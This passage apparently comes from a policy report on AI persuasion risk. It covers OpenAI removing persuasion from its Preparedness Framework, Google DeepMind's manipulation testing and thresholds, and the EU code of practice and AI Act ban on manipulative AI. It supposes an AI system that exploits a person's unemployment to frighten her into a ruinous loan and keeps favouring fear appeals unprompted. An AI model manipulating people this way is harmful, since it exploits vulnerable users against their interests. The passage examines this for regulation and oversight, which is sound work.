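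In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that links dangerous capabilities to safeguards. It had previously rated its o1 model a medium risk for persuasion. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. The revised framework focuses on severe harms that are measurable and either immediate or irreversible. Removing persuasion is consistent with those criteria, because mass persuasion usually works slowly and leaves time to respond. A single fraudulent payment can be immediate and irreversible, but it is much smaller than the disasters the framework is meant to prevent.

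The two companies' positions are more similar than they appear. Google DeepMind also argues that manipulation does harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself. It uses this argument to justify only moderate security for models that reach its threshold. The practical difference is that Google DeepMind has committed to testing for manipulation before a major release.

### European rules

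The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and requires companies that sign it to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. METR (2025) lists the same four in a sample safety framework for developers. OpenAI signed the code, so it is still committed to assessing manipulation even though it dropped persuasion from its own framework.

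The code covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, including through personalised targeting. A rehearsal trial would be relevant to both, but its average result would be much better evidence about large populations than about one official whom a persuader had studied for weeks.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has also banned AI systems that seriously distort people's behaviour through subliminal, deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques, or by exploiting someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, the ban applies only if the practice causes significant harm or is likely to. If Ruth lived in the EU, the ban could well apply to an AI system that used her unemployment to frighten her into a ruinous loan, but probably not to a charity that used the same fear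 to get £5 from her.

The ban doesn't depend on how persuasive a model is, so a company could break it with a weak model or comply with it using a very strong one. A trial could help show that a technique distorts people's choices, but a regulator would also need evidence of what happened to the people involved. Records of the drafts, simulated reactions and scores would be especially useful, because they could show that a system kept choosing appeals to Ruth's fear over honest alternatives, even if nobody had told it to frighten her.

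### For and against a fixed threshold

A company that fixes a threshold in advance finds it harder to explain away a bad result when a profitable model is ready for release. If it also publishes the number and the test, outsiders can check whether it kept its word. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, criticises the framework for still relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Google DeepMind may also raise an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the company decides that the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the main threshold. That is reasonable when the original number was too cautious, but a threshold does little to constrain a company that can move it and doesn't publish it.

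The main difficulty is that nobody knows how many points of persuasive effect would be dangerous. Harm depends on who uses the system, how many people it reaches and what it persuades them to do. A 2-point gain could matter a great deal in a chatbot that advises millions of voters but hardly at all in one that recommends films. A single threshold is also poorly suited to the differences between topics and countries in the Google DeepMind study, and blocking every model above it would prevent beneficial uses of persuasion.

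When Google DeepMind decides whether a release is acceptable, it may consider whether similar models with weaker safeguards are already public, since its own model would then add little risk. This makes sense for one company acting alone, but if every company reasoned this way, the least careful developer would set the standard for all of them. An industry-wide threshold would avoid this, though governments would have to agree on it first.

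The objections to a numerical threshold are strong if crossing it automatically blocks a release, but much weaker if it triggers further assessment. A company could commit to running the five-group trial whenever a plain model's persuasive effect passes a published level, and to having outside experts review the results before release. It should set that level below the one where it expects serious harm, because anyone who can send requests to the finished model can add their own simulated target.
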